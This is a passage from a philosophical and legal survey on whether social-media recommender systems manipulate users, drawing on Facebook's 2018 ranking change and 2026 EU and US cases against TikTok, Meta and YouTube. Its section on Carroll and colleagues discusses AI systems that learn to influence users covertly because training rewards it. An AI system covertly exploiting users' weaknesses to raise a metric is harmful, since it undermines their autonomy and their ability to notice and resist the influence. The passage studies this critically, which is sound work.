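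The 2022 paper *Manipulative Machines* proposes an additional condition, that something manipulates a person by influencing her in a certain way only if its behaviour occurs partly because such behaviour tends to influence her, or others like her, in that way. The condition applies to animals, institutions and machines as well as people.

Brandon would have sent the same message at the same time if Alice had been content, so its effect on an insecure Alice doesn't explain why he sent it. Sharely's algorithm put the photos before the advertisement because that order had brought clicks from people like her. The explanation would be similar if a company had run an experiment and kept whichever version got more clicks.

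Whether Sharely manipulates Alice through her insecurity depends on why party photos lead to clicks. The photos could make people feel left out, or they could make concerts look fun. If only the fun matters, Alice's insecurity is a side effect, and Sharely hasn't manipulated her through it. Suppose 2% of users click on the concert advertisement when it appears alone and 5% click when it follows photos of their friends. The company could try photos of strangers who seem to be enjoying themselves just as much. If 5% still clicked, feeling left out by friends would probably not be the cause of the increase. The same reasoning applies to the change in political views on X. If X's algorithm would have shown the same posts whether or not they changed anyone's views, it didn't manipulate those views in this sense.

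Graff objects that people usually can't explain why a deep neural network produced a particular output, and that a company shouldn't escape blame just because its algorithm is hard to understand. But the condition doesn't require an explanation of every parameter, and an experiment like the one with the photos could provide enough evidence. The objection is stronger for outsiders, who usually can't run such experiments.

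The bee orchid is a harder test. According to the John Templeton Foundation, the flower looks and smells like a bee, so a bee tries to mate with it and picks up pollen. Orchids that resembled bees more closely presumably left more offspring, so the flower looks as it does partly because of its effect on bees. The orchid therefore meets the condition, though it has no brain.

A defender could reply that meeting a necessary condition doesn't make the orchid a manipulator, and that a bee has no rational decision-making for the flower to bypass. The second reply wouldn't apply to a plant whose scent made people crave its fruit against their better judgement, and which had spread because they scattered its seeds. Pepp and colleagues could accept that this plant manipulates people, since their condition covers entities of any kind. But then manipulation can occur with nobody to blame, so showing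 that a feed manipulates its users in this sense wouldn't show that anyone had wronged them.

A related debate concerns the responsibility of the person affected. Xiaofei Liu considers cases in which a natural force changes someone's mind just as a manipulator might, and argues that they favour theories that focus on the manipulator. Gabriel De Marco replies that these cases give no reason to abandon the view that responsibility depends on whether the change bypassed the person's control over her own mind. On that view, Alice's responsibility for buying the tickets depends on how the feed affected her, not on whether anyone meant it to.

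### Carelessness about reasons

On Klenk's own account, a manipulator aims to make someone do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing so. He need not want to deceive or confuse her, but he must have an aim, so the account still requires something like an intention.

A parent may have an excellent reason for wanting a small child to brush her teeth, but promise her a sticker instead of explaining it. This can count as manipulation for Klenk, who suspects that manipulation by parents of young children is often permissible. He doesn't treat the word as a moral verdict. He also discusses reminders from Headspace, a meditation app. On his definition, the reminders are manipulative if the designers would have chosen them even if they revealed no reason to meditate. (The manuscript of his article gives the opposite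 answer at this point, apparently by mistake.)

By this standard, Sharely manipulates Alice if the company or its software aims at her clicks, because neither chose the order of posts to show her a good reason to go out. Brandon might be manipulating her too, if he would have been just as happy to write "You're coming on Saturday!" as to tell her who was playing, because then he didn't care whether his message gave her a reason. Klenk accepts that much ordinary selling is manipulative in his sense, but the label then no longer separates the worrying cases from the harmless ones.

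| Account | Does Sharely manipulate Alice? | Does Brandon? | Does the orchid manipulate the bee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noggle | Only if someone meant to make her thinking worse by his own standards | No | No |
| Baron | Only if someone had an aim and was reckless about how to achieve it | No | No |
| Susser and colleagues | Only if someone deliberately hid the influence and exploited a weakness | No | No |
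| Pepp and colleagues | Possibly, if her insecurity helps to explain the order of posts | No | Possibly, since it meets their condition |
| Klenk | Yes, if the company or its software aims at clicks | Only if he didn't care whether he gave her a reason | No, because it has no aim |

Klenk also suggests that machines may be unable to influence people in any other way, because most of them can't grasp cause and effect, let alone what makes something a reason. That argument, published in 2022, looks weaker now that language models can state reasons for a recommendation. Calling a machine careless is also questionable, because carelessness requires the ability to take care. A driver has that ability, but a ranker that can't consider reasons is more like a loose roof tile. The carelessness more naturally belongs to whoever put the ranker to use.

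### Where the intention could be

If manipulation requires an intention, critics who accuse Sharely of manipulation have to identify who or what has that intention. Graff considers the company, its staff and the algorithm, and argues that the intention can't be securely attributed to any of them.

Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions, and most theories of group intentions reduce them to the intentions of individuals. Another possible view is that a company has an intention whenever attributing one to it helps explain its decisions and statements. Graff replies that companies control their statements too carefully for those statements to be good evidence. The philosophers Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen cite Google's advice that app developers maximise revenue by considering several ways of making money. Graff points out that this advice doesn't specify what kind of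 influence anyone should use.

The staff may not have the intention either. At Sharely, one team might train the model to predict clicks, another might mix advertisements with friends' photos, and a third might add the time of day as an input. The combined effect on lonely users could be foreseeable to the company as a whole even though no individual foresaw it, and nobody can intend an effect she couldn't foresee.

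Graff argues that people who want to restrain the platforms shouldn't base their case on the disputed claim that the algorithm has intentions. He doesn't try to prove that it lacks them.

These arguments show only that an intention may be missing or hard to prove, and evidence about intentions sometimes comes from inside a company. According to a Facebook document leaked in 2017, the company could work out when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless" and needed a confidence boost. Facebook denied using this information to target advertisements. If staff had used it to make teenagers buy things out of unwarranted insecurity, Noggle's account would clearly have applied to them. X's former head of product remarked that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait. A company can know about an effect without intending it, but continuing to cause it may be the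 kind of recklessness that Baron has in mind.

### Wrongful risks to autonomy

Graff proposes judging online influence without looking for an intention. On his autonomy risk view, online influence is wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it. The wrong is pro tanto, meaning other considerations could outweigh it. He takes no position on whether to call such influence manipulation.

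His model is negligence. If a housing company neglects a building and it collapses on the tenants, the company has wronged them whatever it intended. Someone who exposes people to asbestos has wronged them before anyone knows who will develop cancer. On this view, the orchid does no wrong because it can't act otherwise, and neither does Brandon, because he had no way of predicting the risk.

For Graff, an autonomous person acts on genuine reasons, and her decisions fit her longer-term commitments. Fake news threatens autonomy because a falsehood isn't a genuine reason for anything. In Alice's case, the threat can be to her commitments. Suppose she has decided to spend her evenings learning French. She may have a genuine reason to go to the concert, but her insecurity makes that reason seem more important than it otherwise would. One missed evening hardly matters, but her autonomy suffers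 if the feed draws her away so often that her evenings no longer reflect any plan of her own.

Even a serious reason can have this effect, as Graff shows by extending an example of Noggle's. A man with limited money to give has chosen the World Wildlife Fund after long thought. An acquaintance who knows about his decision vividly describes the plight of starving children in Rwanda. The children's need is real, but the acquaintance has made it harder for the man to keep to his decision. A considerate person would appeal to emotions this way only for reasons he thought particularly important, whereas a feed does it whenever that is likely to raise its metrics. The feed can also respond to signs of mood that an acquaintance wouldn't notice, such as cursor movements.

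Telling users why they see something solves only part of the problem. Facebook might explain an advertisement for bath bombs by mentioning the user's interest in hair care pages. If Sharely told Alice that her activity suggested an interest in livelier evenings, she could consider whether that was true. But she could agree with the explanation and still keep putting off her French.

### Objections to the risk view

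Nys and Engelen object that views like this assume people would choose autonomously if the platform left them alone. They argue that chance features of people's surroundings would interfere with their choices anyway. Graff answers that autonomy comes in degrees, so a platform does wrong only if it makes people substantially less autonomous. He thinks platforms do this, because their algorithms target individual weaknesses in a way everyday life does not.

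This answer depends on evidence, and the comparison with asbestos is weak on that point. Researchers can compare cancer rates in people who were and weren't exposed to asbestos, but they have no equally clear measure of lost autonomy. Graff offers his examples as illustrations and concedes that findings on social media and self-esteem are somewhat inconclusive. The smartphone study by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song supports his claim that people act against their own plans, but it didn't isolate the effect of ranking.

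The view may also be too broad. A supermarket that puts chocolate beside the till predictably tempts shoppers who have resolved to eat less of it, and it could put the chocolate elsewhere. Graff could reply that the risk is smaller and less personal, but he sets no threshold and doubts that philosophers can draw a sharp line.

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) agrees that recommenders frustrate the desires people endorse on reflection, because clicks give little information about those desires, but argues that recommendations can also help people understand themselves by leading them to question who they are. Brown gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. A colleague's question might make her realise this, and presumably a feed full of painters could too. Alice might likewise discover that she never much wanted to learn French.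 This is consistent with Graff's view, which allows people to revise their plans in response to experience, but it makes the view harder to apply. An observer who sees only that the French lessons have stopped can't tell whether Alice has changed her mind or lost control of her evenings. Alice may not be sure either, since, as Brown warns, people can draw false conclusions about themselves from recommendations they don't understand.

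Finally, negligence seems too mild a charge for the worst cases. A company that discovered Alice's insecurity and deliberately used it to sell tickets would be doing something worse than a company that failed to take precautions. Baron can explain the difference by the first company's attitude towards Alice. Graff can condemn both companies, but he would have to bring intentions back in to explain why the first is worse.

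### Intent without a mind

Carroll and colleagues want to detect manipulation that an AI system's designers did not intend. They identify four features, or "axes", that a definition of manipulation might use. These axes give mixed results when applied to Alice's feed.

| Axis | What it concerns | Alice's feed |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Whether influencing the user raises the system's score in training | Present if her insecurity leads to clicks |
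| Intent | Whether the system acts through a reasoning or planning process about how its behaviour affects an objective | Arguable for clicks, doubtful for insecurity |
| Covertness | How far the user is unaware of the way the system is trying to change her | High, since she sees the posts but not why they come in that order |
| Harm | Whether the user would have been better off without the influence | Depends on how much the lost evenings matter to her |

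Carroll and colleagues use intent to identify systems that reliably act on an incentive, since a system may have an incentive but never learn to act on it. They say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this isn't a claim about minds or moral status, and that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe.

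Hal Ashton, one of the four researchers, proposes a more detailed test based on criminal law. Under this test, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Sharely's algorithm could have shown other posts, it records and forecasts clicks, and clicks raise its score. If a forecast counts as foresight, the algorithm intends Alice's clicks. It doesn't intend her insecurity unless it can also detect and predict that feeling. Graff thinks this is possible in principle, since an algorithm could learn to produce an emotion, check for signs of it and then show a suitable advertisement.

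A forecast may not count as foresight, because a ranker may have learned only that certain posts and clicks tend to occur together, without any model of one causing the other. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, and that existing definitions are hard to apply without access to a system's objective and its model of the world.

Leaving intent out causes a different problem, because accidents could then count as manipulation. A system that tries posts at random might happen to show one that covertly harms a user and raises the system's score. That looks like an accident, especially if the system doesn't do it again. But intentional influence isn't always manipulation. A program that learns the best order for maths exercises has an incentive to change students' beliefs, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. Students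 can also agree to the change, as they do when they ask for help with maths.

Covertness and harm are no easier to measure. Asking people whether a system influenced them may itself encourage them to say yes. To assess harm, researchers have to decide what the user's life would have been like without the system and whether it would have been better, and people with different values will disagree. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could ask users how much time they want to spend on the platform next month, take the answer into account, and later ask whether they approve of any change in themselves. They note that platforms have a conflict of interest, because some users will ask for less of what the company sells.

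Asking Alice about her evenings would also give her a chance to tell Sharely about the French. Staff who read her answer and kept sending her the same photos and advertisements could no longer say that they couldn't have foreseen the risk to her plans, whether or not their software can intend anything.

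## Who is in control: the software, the company or the user

If Sharely's staff know what their feed does to Alice's evenings and leave it running, it seems natural to say that the company controls her and the recommender is only the company's instrument. On this view, the software doesn't need aims of its own, any more than a steering wheel does. The staff are agents under every definition, and they decide which reactions the ranker predicts, how much each one counts and which version to keep after an experiment.

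This is a good description of some of a feed's effects. It fails for effects that the staff neither foresee nor check.

### Control through a controller

A person who sets a thermostat controls the room's temperature through it. This is called nested control. Similarly, a company could control how long people stay on an app through a recommender that picks every post, even if no employee sees the posts.

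Nested control depends on what the inner controller senses. Suppose a candle makes the thermostat's sensor read 3 degrees too high on an ordinary day, when the baseline heating would hold the room at 20. With the dial at 20 and a gain of 9,

room = 20 + 9 × (20 − (room + 3))

which gives 17.3 degrees. The sensor reads 20.3, so an owner who looks only at the thermostat's display will think that all is well. If she knows about the candle, she can set the dial to 23 in advance, which brings the room back to 20. If she doesn't, she can carry in a second thermometer, notice the cold and turn the dial up until the room is warm enough. An owner who does neither still helps to cause the cold, but she isn't controlling it.

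A company can adjust its recommender's weights and see the result in the engagement it logs. To control anything else about its users, such as their mood or their politics, it has to predict the effect or measure it separately. Once staff know about an effect and how to change it, they have control over it in Dennett's 1984 sense, even if they leave it alone.

### Facebook's change of 2018

*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, 2021), a CNN article, describes a case in which we can see what staff knew and when. It draws on internal Facebook documents that lawyers for the whistleblower Frances Haugen gave to Congress.

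In late 2017, people were liking, commenting on and resharing Facebook posts less than before. In just over a month, Facebook staff built a new metric called meaningful social interactions, or MSI, and in January 2018 the company announced that it would use MSI to rank the News Feed. The staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also drew on experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how much more people would post as a result.

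| Interaction | Points in the first half of 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or a reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment needed only about five different words to count as significant. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

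Some of this predated MSI. According to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Facebook had counted an emoji reaction as five likes since 2017. A spokeswoman told Metz that the ranking already took likes, comments and shares into account, and that MSI was not a "sea change". Metz doesn't give the earlier weight for a comment.

Leaving closeness aside, a birthday photo with 100 likes and 2 significant comments would score 100 + 60 = 160 points. A political complaint with 20 likes, 10 "angry" reactions and 10 significant comments would score 20 + 50 + 300 = 370. A significant comment earns the same points whether it is a congratulation or an insult. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that the company's document mentioned no survey questions about the content of posts or comments, so the surveys could show that people valued comments without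 showing which ones.

In a research note from November 2019, staff wrote that MSI had raised likes, comments, daily use, revenue and time spent on the feed during 2018. Facebook's use of MSI is closer to regulation than anything in the experiments on feeds, because the company detected a fall in engagement and acted to reverse it. It also made a correction after staff found in April 2018 that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. By the end of September, Facebook was mixing in more recommended video in 11 countries.

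Facebook responded much more slowly to other effects. In November 2018, one of its researchers found that BuzzFeed links drew more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, then found the same for 13 other popular publishers and domains. By April 2019, staff had recorded complaints from several European parties that the new ranking rewarded provocative posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative. Outsiders could see signs of this too. Nieman Lab (2021) describes a 2019 report that found divisive topics such as abortion and guns rising and "angry" reactions dominating many pages.

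All of this is weaker than experimental evidence. The Polish figure is one party's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party that campaigns negatively has a reason to blame Facebook. But Facebook's staff took the complaints seriously enough to circulate them.

Facebook later cut the weight on "angry" to 1.5, and in September 2020 it announced internally that the weight would fall to zero around 1 October. It also planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments. The announcement came nearly two years after the memo on negative comments, whereas the correction for India took about five months. In the example above, most of the complaint's points come from comments, so removing the "angry" points would lower its score only from 370 to 320, still twice the photo's.

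Executives therefore controlled average engagement fairly well for a time, but by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that MSI no longer increased the number of visits. Executives did not control the tone of Polish politics in 2018, since nothing in the documents suggests that they predicted the change or were measuring it. After April 2019 they could no longer claim not to know, and they had at least some power to act. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that an employee had briefed Mark Zuckerberg in April 2020 on removing a boost for posts likely to pass through long chains of reshares. By her account, he was willing to test the idea but not to launch it if it reduced MSI much. If so, he accepted a known side effect without aiming at it.

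Setting the weights also didn't guarantee control over the result. Once parties had reorganised their campaigns around negative posts, lowering the weight on anger might not have brought back the kind of posts they used to write.

### Creators and advertisers

Facebook tested MSI three times on a subset of users before launch. Such tests can measure how those users react but are likely to miss how the people who write posts react, because writers respond to their whole audience.

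Suppose a party's positive posts reach 10,000 people and its negative ones 9,000. If everyone had a new ranking, the positive posts would reach 8,000 and the negative ones 14,000.

| Share of users with the new ranking | Reach of a positive post | Reach of a negative post |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 1% | 9,980 | 9,050 |
| All | 8,000 | 14,000 |

During a test on 1% of users, the party still does better with positive posts, so it has no reason to change. After the launch, it does much better with negative ones. The company would see the party's response only after launch, and only if someone looked at what parties were posting.

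Creators who adapt in this way can also control an audience. A publisher that watches its click figures and rewrites headlines until clicks recover is regulating its readers' clicks, much like the friend who keeps changing his argument about the cinema. The recommender is the publisher's instrument too, though the publisher can't set its weights, which may change overnight. Advertisers can influence the recommender more directly. Graff mentions that they can aim advertisements at people with particular likes or interests, and that the platform combines these instructions with its own predictions. So when Alice clicks on the concert advertisement, the ticket seller may have chosen what kind of person to reach, and Sharely may have chosen when to show her the advertisement.

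### The user's own controls

Users set some of the inputs. They choose which accounts to follow, can often switch to a chronological feed, and can delete the app. Platforms have also added tools that let users adjust their feeds in words. In December 2025 Instagram introduced Your Algorithm, which lists the topics the system has inferred from a user's viewing and lets her ask for more or less of each. In February 2026 Threads added Dear Algo, which adjusts a user's feed for three days after she writes a public post describing what she wants to see.

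These tools make the user more like the owner with the dial because they let her state a target. Otherwise, the system treats what she does as a measurement, and she can correct it only by watching or skipping things. TikTok relies on this argument in its dispute with the European Commission. According to the Los Angeles Times' *TikTok faces fine over algorithm that steers users toward harmful videos* (2026), the company says it gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience".

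The Commission disagrees, and the audits of YouTube's feedback buttons give some reason to doubt such tools in general. In November 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's "not interested" button may not be enough to change what the feed shows. AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) lists the changes the Commission suggested, including relying more on what users say they want and no longer using viewing time to choose videos.

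The second change could matter more than another button. Suppose a feed gives a video one point for each second of predicted viewing and subtracts 10 points if the user has rejected its topic. A user has rejected dieting videos but would still watch one for 40 seconds, so it scores 30. It ranks above a gardening video that she would watch for 20 seconds, which scores 20. If viewing time didn't count, the dieting video would score −10 and the gardening video 0, so the gardening video would rank first. The user can reject a topic in both cases, but the company decides how much that affects the ranking.

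Defaults weaken her control further. In February the European Commission criticised TikTok's screen-time tools for being easy to dismiss (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). Having to resist the next video in order to stop is different from having to ask for it. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (2026), Dittmer argues on behalf of Amnesty International that safe settings should be the default and that many present tools offer only "an illusion of agency". That phrase is too strong for a tool that demonstrably changes the feed, but evidence that a tool does so ought to come from tests rather than from the company's description.

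An adult is free to leave a platform, which is a good reason to deny that it controls her as a jailer controls a prisoner. But this freedom gives her only crude control, because it lets her choose only between this feed and no feed. Leaving is also harder when her friends are still there, as with the students who would have paid for everyone to give up TikTok together. And leaving doesn't protect her from the feed's effects on other people. A Polish voter who deleted Facebook in 2018 would still have had a government elected partly by people who kept using it.

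### Whether power needs a holder

Spanish parties told Facebook that they felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. Facebook's staff hadn't planned the cycle, and each party could say it was only keeping up with its rivals. If power over people must belong to someone, it is hard to say who held it here.

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that only agents can dominate. In *Republicanism* (1997), he says that a party dominates a person if it can interfere arbitrarily in her choices, meaning without having to take account of her interests as she sees them. It need not ever interfere, so a slave with a kind master is still dominated. The dominating party can be a group, such as a company, but not a mere system or network. Interference must also be more or less intentional, although Pettit includes conduct that might be called negligent. He wants to distinguish the harm that people may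 do to each other from bad luck and scarcity.

On this account, a ranker doesn't dominate anyone, but a company may dominate its users simply because it can change the ranker's weights without consulting them. It may do so even if the feed has only good effects. A realistic option to leave counts against domination, and so do laws that make the company answer for its choices.

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes the "intermediary power" of those who govern the systems that connect people. They shape how people can deal with each other through these systems, including who can reach whom and on what terms. Facebook exercised this power over the parties and their voters by changing what each kind of campaigning would achieve, without giving orders about how to campaign. Lazar thinks such power requires justification of what it is used for, how it is used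 and who is entitled to use it.

Pettit and Lazar can agree about Facebook, since both can treat the company as holding power that it exercises through software. Lazar's approach is better suited to the effects on relations between users, because it doesn't require Facebook to have interfered with any particular choice. Pettit's is better suited to deciding who must answer for an effect. For him, a cycle that no agent controls may be harmful and may leave people open to domination, but it isn't itself domination. That seems right if calling something domination is meant to accuse someone. People trapped in the cycle still have a complaint against whoever can change the rules, though.

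*Beyond possessive agency*, a critique of European and British law, goes further than either. It places agency in the exchange between the user's actions and the algorithm's, rather than treating it as something the user or the platform possesses. This fits the feedback loop well, since the user and the algorithm produce the feed together. It would be difficult to base law on this view, because courts can only fine people or organisations. The critique also claims that current laws treat platforms as neutral tools, but the Commission hasn't applied them that way recently.

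### Legal responsibility for effects

Lawmakers have found ways to hold a company responsible without proving that it meant to control anyone. The EU's AI Act, whose bans have applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. Because the effect is enough, a regulator need not show that distortion was the goal. But the regulator may still have to show some intent for manipulative techniques, since the Act requires them to be "purposefully" manipulative. The ban also applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A small average shift in opinion, like the one in the experiment on X,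 would not prove all this.

The Digital Services Act focuses less on techniques and requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks, including foreseeable ones, that arise from the design or operation of their services. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president, said the act makes platforms responsible for the effects they can have on their users.

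The Commission's case against TikTok applies this rule to things the company failed to check. In February 2026 it provisionally found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. In terms of nested control, the Commission is accusing the company of not using a second measure to check the software. *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026) calls the case the first enforcement action aimed at a platform's harmful architecture instead of illegal content, data protection or competition.

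The February findings covered features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications as well as the recommender. In July the Commission issued a second set, on risks to children. A third, on 6 November, focused on the For You algorithm, and a senior official admitted to reporters that the EU was targeting TikTok's engagement-based business model. TikTok calls the findings inaccurate. As of mid-November it had not yet formally responded, and the Commission had not made a final decision on a fine, which could reach 6% of annual turnover.

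In Los Angeles, a jury reached a similar result through negligence law. In March 2026 it found Meta and YouTube liable to a 20-year-old woman, known as Kaley or KGM, who said she had become hooked on Instagram and YouTube as a child. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Instagram, YouTube found liable in lawsuit alleging they were designed to addict* (2026), jurors had to decide whether the companies had designed their products negligently and had failed to warn her of the dangers. They didn't have to decide whether anyone had controlled her. They awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and $3 million in punitive damages. California reserves punitive damages for malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety, so the companies' state of mind mattered to the punishment but not to the finding of negligence.

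Lawyers for the companies blamed Kaley's difficult home life and the pandemic. Erwin Chemerinsky, dean of the law school at UC Berkeley, thought the case should never have reached a jury, because all media try to keep people coming back. The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, and both companies have appealed (Los Angeles Times, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026; ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). A second trial began in October with two more young plaintiffs. Meta settled with both, leaving Snap as the only defendant (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026), but a settlement does not establish who was responsible.

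The appeals may depend on whose choices a feed expresses. Section 230 of a 1996 law protects American platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Comments on the Jury Verdict in the Los Angeles Social Media Addiction* (2026) calls the line between design and publishing illusory, since a feed consists of other people's posts and designing it means deciding how to present them. This objection is serious for ranking, which can't be described without the posts, but weaker for autoplay, which starts the next video whatever it is about.

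If ranking is an editorial decision, the First Amendment may protect it. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited content moderation, the U.S. Supreme Court majority treated platforms' enforcement of their own content standards as protected expression. But in a footnote quoted in JOLT Digest, the majority declined to address algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online" without regard to independent content standards.

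Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the same point in a separate opinion. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*, she accepted that people who use an algorithm to remove posts they object to are making an expressive choice. She suggested that this might not be true of an algorithm that just shows each user "whatever the algorithm thinks the user will like". Her view matters because only five justices, including her, joined the majority in full (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two others, also asked whether decisions that even a system's programmers don't understand are as expressive as human ones.

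Facebook's "angry" weight shows how hard it would be to apply Barrett's distinction. The ranker responded to what users did, but people had decided that an "angry" reaction should count for five points, and later for none. In July 2020, staff chose between 0 and 0.5 after asking the communications team which figure would be easier to defend in public. These were human decisions about what to promote, though they did not select any particular message. A company that wants constitutional protection for its ranking has reason to emphasise such decisions, but in a negligence case they make it harder to argue that users controlled what they saw.
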